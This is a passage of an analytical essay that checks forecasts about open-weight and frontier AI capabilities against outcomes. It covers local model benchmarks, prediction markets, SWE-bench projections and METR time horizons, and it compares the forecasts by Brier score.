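### A 32B model and GPT-5.1

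Engineered Intelligence's February 2026 timetable forecast that the best local 32B coding model would roughly match GPT-5.1 by August, the only one of its dates that has passed.

That forecast was right on the benchmarks of the time. Qwen3.8-27B came out in mid-August and scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index. At the start of the year, two months after GPT-5.1 appeared, no model had scored above 51. The index changed slightly between those dates, but probably not by enough to reverse the result.

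The model's later drop to 20 points on version 5 doesn't overturn that verdict, because GPT-5.1 would lose points on the harder tests too.

### Phones, laptops and GPT-3.5

Osman also said that an iPhone can now run a model of GPT-4o's quality, again without naming the model or a test. The claim is clearly right on some tests, such as GPQA Diamond, where VibeThinker-3B, which would fit on a phone, scored 70, while GPT-4o and all earlier models scored 62 or less. But small models are almost certainly still worse than GPT-4o at recalling obscure facts, since Li found that those from 2026 store little more factual knowledge than earlier models of the same size.

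Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* provides a longer record. For each of five dates, it lists a leading open-weight model that fits in 128 GB and runs at five tokens a second or faster on the best MacBook Pro available at the time. All scores are from version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index.

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 16 |
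| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 |

A straight line fitted in March 2025 to the first three scores would have risen by 0.4 points a month and predicted a score of 21 for May 2026. People could still download the older Qwen in early 2025, so its score of 16 should arguably replace the 14 recorded then, which raises the prediction to 25. The actual score was 47, about twice either prediction. The article attributes the first big jump to the arrival of mixture-of-experts models in August 2025. A laptop with enough memory can run these at a bearable speed.

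A forecaster who trusted the trend would have been far too pessimistic, but largely because of a change that helps machines with a lot of memory and would have helped much less on a 32 GB card. The scores also come from full-precision copies in data centres. The DeepSeek model fits on the laptop only with most of its parameters stored at about 2 bits each, so it would score below 47 there.

Traders on Manifold bet on a much lower target, GPT-3.5's performance. In *Size of smallest open-source LLM marching GPT 3.5's performance in 2025? (GB)*, they forecast how little memory a model would need to match it by the end of that year. A model qualified with 70% on MMLU or 35% on GPQA Diamond, and compressed versions counted.

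In spring 2025 the market's creator thought the answer was slightly more than 16 GB. A commenter on Manifold then pointed to a paper in which an 8-bit version of Qwen3 4B passed 70% on MMLU, which put the answer below 6 GB. That drop came only partly from better models, and partly from somebody testing a compressed one. By September traders expected 1.83 GB. Their average forecast can't be scored without the creator's final figure, but they were right to expect a figure far below the estimates from a few months earlier.

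The prices were also rough, because only eight people had bet. Traders still gave a 6% chance to sizes above 6 GB, even though Qwen3 4B had already ruled them out.

The rule lets a model qualify through a lucky run. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing scores about 25%. A model whose true accuracy is 30% has about a 6% chance of scoring 35% or more in one run. If developers release 20 such models, the chance that at least one qualifies is about 70%.

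### The coding gap at the end of 2025

Manifold's *Will open LLMs match closed-source LLMs on coding* (2024) has a clearer rule. The test was whether the best closed model would lead the best open-weight one by less than 50 points in LM Arena's coding ratings on 31 December 2025. In July 2024 the gap was 58 points, at which the leader should win 58% of the votes, compared with 57% at 50 points. The gap had to shrink only slightly, yet in January 2025 traders gave this a 29% chance.

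On the Brier score, where lower is better, a 29% forecast scores 0.08 if the event doesn't happen and 0.50 if it does, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. Forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they actually believe. If the true chance is 29%, someone who says so can expect an average score of 0.21, while someone who exaggerates their confidence and says 5% can expect 0.26.

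Traders were probably right to doubt that the gap would close. In February 2026, some weeks after the deadline, Opus 4.5 led the best open models by 78 to 95 points on the coding leaderboard that Engineered Intelligence used. The leading score had risen slightly by March, when CodeSOTA's *AI Code Arena* (2026) listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 1548 and Anthropic models in the top three places. If the answer was no, the 29% forecast scores 0.08.

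A different ranking could have produced a different result. According to FutureSearch's *Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model* (2026), the gap in LM Arena's general text ratings was only 36 points in mid-2026. LM Arena has also had more than one coding ranking, and the market's creator proposed in a comment to use whichever was most sophisticated when the market resolved. Under that proposal, LM Arena's later design choices could have affected the result.

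The deadline also mattered, since a market closing in the summer of 2025 might have resolved the other way. In a chart of overall ratings by the investor Tunguz (2026), open and closed models stay close for nearly a year after DeepSeek-R1, until GPT-5.2 widens the gap again around the turn of 2026. One trader had bet on yes partly because they expected the ratings to saturate eventually and make the gap look smaller than it was, but this hadn't happened in coding by early 2026.

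### A surprise on Metaculus

The site Metaculus combines probability forecasts from volunteers. Its question *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) covered several years. The answer was no for 2024 and yes for 2025.

Forecasters did not expect the question to resolve yes. In December 2024, only weeks before the deadline, the probability for 2025 on Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* was 15%. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.85² ≈ 0.72, far worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. A separate Metaculus question with 18 forecasters was at 20%, for a score of 0.64. DeepSeek released its V3 model six days before the deadline, which may have changed the answer.

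One such miss shows that people who follow the field closely can underestimate open models even over a few weeks, because a single release can decide the outcome. It doesn't prove that the forecasters were careless, since about one in seven events with a 15% probability should happen.

The standard for "frontier" must have been fairly generous here. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model than V3, was 130 days behind the best closed models when it came out later in January 2025. The answer would therefore have been different if the question had asked about first place.

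The forecasters had forecast 25% for 2026, but Metaculus annulled that part of the question before the date arrived, so nobody received a score for it.

### A date for convergence

Dborin's June forecast can be checked most precisely, because Raschka measured how far open-weight models lagged on 3 December 2026, the date for which Dborin had predicted no lag. Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' Progress Index that day with 368 points, while the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, so the lag was about three months.

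Dborin's average lag over 18 benchmarks, just under five months, was more accurate than the downward trend used to forecast the date. A forecaster who repeated the four-month average that Epoch AI found for early 2026 would have been off by less than a month.

The result depends on when the lag is measured. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and it then grew by a day every day because no stronger open model followed. Comparing lags at release avoids this problem, and those lags have not fallen steadily. Raschka gives 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

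How Dborin's forecast turned out also depends on the version of the index. Dborin fitted the trend to the main Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) revised on 27 October. On the old version, 4.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind the leader, and one could generously have said that open models had practically caught up. On version 5, Kimi was 12 points behind. Moonshot hadn't yet released its weights, and the best downloadable models were 26 points behind.

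Coding was the only area where Dborin had found almost no lag. The two coding tests in version 5 later gave conflicting results. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, more than any closed model, although the previous Kimi had scored only 21.5% in Cognition's comparison. On FrontierCode 2.0, a set of private tasks that count as solved only if a project's maintainers would accept the change, the best open-weight model scored 28% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46%. A forecast that open models would match the frontier in coding by December 2026 would therefore have come true on Terminal-Bench but clearly failed on FrontierCode.

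### Forecasts of the frontier itself

Forecasts of frontier models' own coding ability have had better-defined targets, and some have come close. In February 2025, Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* projected scores on SWE-bench Verified for January 2026. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, extrapolated LM Arena ratings in a straight line from release dates, then used an S-shaped curve to convert the ratings into test scores. It chose this method after trying six on 38 older models.

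The forecast for January 2026 was 87% for a model with a carefully tuned harness. The best score that month was 80.9%, from Claude Opus 4.5, so the forecast was six points too high. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 87.6% that spring, about three months later than forecast. The test's many faulty problems may have contributed to the overestimate, because a curve that levels off near 100% will overshoot if some problems are broken.

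Apollo's forecast of 54% for a model in a basic harness was far too low. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in the SWE-bench maintainers' simple harness in February 2026, although Apollo had used a different harness. Apollo had also expected careful tuning to add 33 points, but by early 2026 it added about four. Newer models need much less help from the harness, which fits the finding that harnesses matter more for weak models than for strong ones.

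Some of the researchers thought both forecasts were too cautious, because the method did not account for recent gains from letting models reason for longer. This turned out to be true of the forecast for the basic harness but not of the one for the tuned harness.

In *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, made a narrower forecast of GPT-5's 50% time horizon on METR's tasks. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 1.5 hours, and horizons had recently been doubling every four months. GPT-5 was due about four months after o3, so the trend implied a horizon of 3 hours. Greenblatt expected GPT-5 to fall slightly below the trend and predicted 2.75 hours.

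METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, or 2 hours 41 minutes after excluding failures that weren't the model's fault. Greenblatt's forecast was 20% above the lower figure, an error of about one month if the horizon doubles every four months. He had first published a forecast of 3.5 hours because he misremembered o3's horizon as 2 hours. If he hadn't corrected this before GPT-5 came out, he would have been off by two and a half months, so a wrong starting point can cause a larger error than a wrong growth rate.

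A commenter on his post checked *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, over the same period. In the scenario, agents reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified and 65% on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, by mid-2025. The best published scores that summer were about 75% and 60%. The SWE-bench forecast was early by most of a year.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made the opposite mistake. In mid-January 2026 she forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. The record at the time was about 5 hours, and extrapolating the long-run trend gave slightly under 20.

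In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra withdrew her earlier forecast, which implied only one more doubling in ten months, in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). Her new guess was over 100 hours, which implies a doubling about every 3.3 months.

The year isn't over, so neither forecast has an official result yet, and there may never be one. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra doubted that her colleagues could build long enough tasks in time to measure the best models at year's end.

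### Which way the errors went

| Forecast | Made | Rule | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osman: Opus 4.5 quality on one RTX PRO 6000 | December 2025 | None | Behind on four coding tests in March 2026, level on one in April | Declared correct too early |
| Engineered Intelligence: 32B model matches GPT-5.1 by August 2026 | February 2026 | None | Matched on the index of the time | None on that index |
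| Manifold: smallest model equal to GPT-3.5, 1.83 GB expected | September 2025 | 70% on MMLU or 35% on GPQA Diamond | Below 6 GB | Not scorable |
| Manifold: coding gap under 50 points, 29% | January 2025 | LM Arena coding ratings, 31 December 2025 | Probably no | Brier score 0.08 |
| Metaculus: frontier open-source model on 1 January 2025, 15% | December 2024 | Metaculus's definition of "frontier" | Yes | Brier score 0.72, too pessimistic |
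| Metaculus: the same for 2026, 25% | December 2024 | The same | Annulled | None |
| Dborin: no lag on 3 December 2026 | June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 93 days on the Progress Index | Three months too optimistic |
| Apollo Research: 87% with a tuned harness | February 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 | 80.9% | 6 points too high |
| Apollo Research: 54% with a basic harness | February 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 | 76.8% | 23 points too low |
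| *AI 2027*: 85% | 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | About 75% | 10 points too high |
| Greenblatt: 2.75 hours for GPT-5 | July 2025 | METR's time horizon | 2 hours 17 minutes | 20% too high |
| Cotra: 24 hours | January 2026 | METR's time horizon, end of 2026 | About 12 hours by February | Too low, by her own judgement |

Forecasters have erred in both directions, so no simple correction applies to the forecasts that are still open. Whether the target is fixed or moving seems to matter more. Small models reached the fixed targets of GPT-3.5, GPT-5.1 and, on some tests, Opus 4.5 within a few months of when people expected. Forecasts that open models would catch up with a moving frontier have mostly failed. The exception is the Metaculus question for 2025, which evidently didn't require an open model to rank first.

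Forecasts over short periods also did well, as expected. Greenblatt extrapolated a single doubling, whereas Osman's open forecast for the RTX 5090 depends on four and a half halvings in a row. The same proportional error would move Osman's date by about four months.

### Who judges, and which forecasts people remember

Osman judged his own prediction, and he told a friendly audience about a post that had already gone viral. Forecasts selected this way are a poor sample. If 200 people each post a bold prediction with a 10% chance of coming true, about 20 will be right, and those 20 are the ones who will bring it up in a talk a year later. An audience that hears only from them will think bold predictions are usually correct.

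A vague forecast is hard to score, even with an outside judge. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote, "Open source AI models will soon become unbeatable. Period." He gave no date or test. The Manifold market *Is LeCun right that open-source AI will soon become 'unbeatable'?* set a deadline at the end of 2025 and left the decision to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI. It resolved to no. Few people who follow the leaderboards would dispute that result, but LeCun didn't write the market's rule and could argue that "soon" hasn't passed yet.

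Manifold's market *Will open-source AI win (through 2025)?* went worse. Its rule combined total output, real-world use and prestige. The person settling it first suggested 25%, which was the open models' 30% share of the text generated through one large service, minus five points for lower prestige. Another user found this a little arbitrary, and the market finally resolved at 7%. Nothing about the models had changed, but a bet on yes paid less than a third of what it would have at 25%.

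The record is also very short. Only two independent forecasts about open models had both a probability and a likely yes-or-no outcome: 15% on Metaculus and 29% on Manifold. Their average Brier score is 0.40, which is worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. If DeepSeek had released V3 a week later and the Metaculus answer had been no, the average would have been an excellent 0.05.
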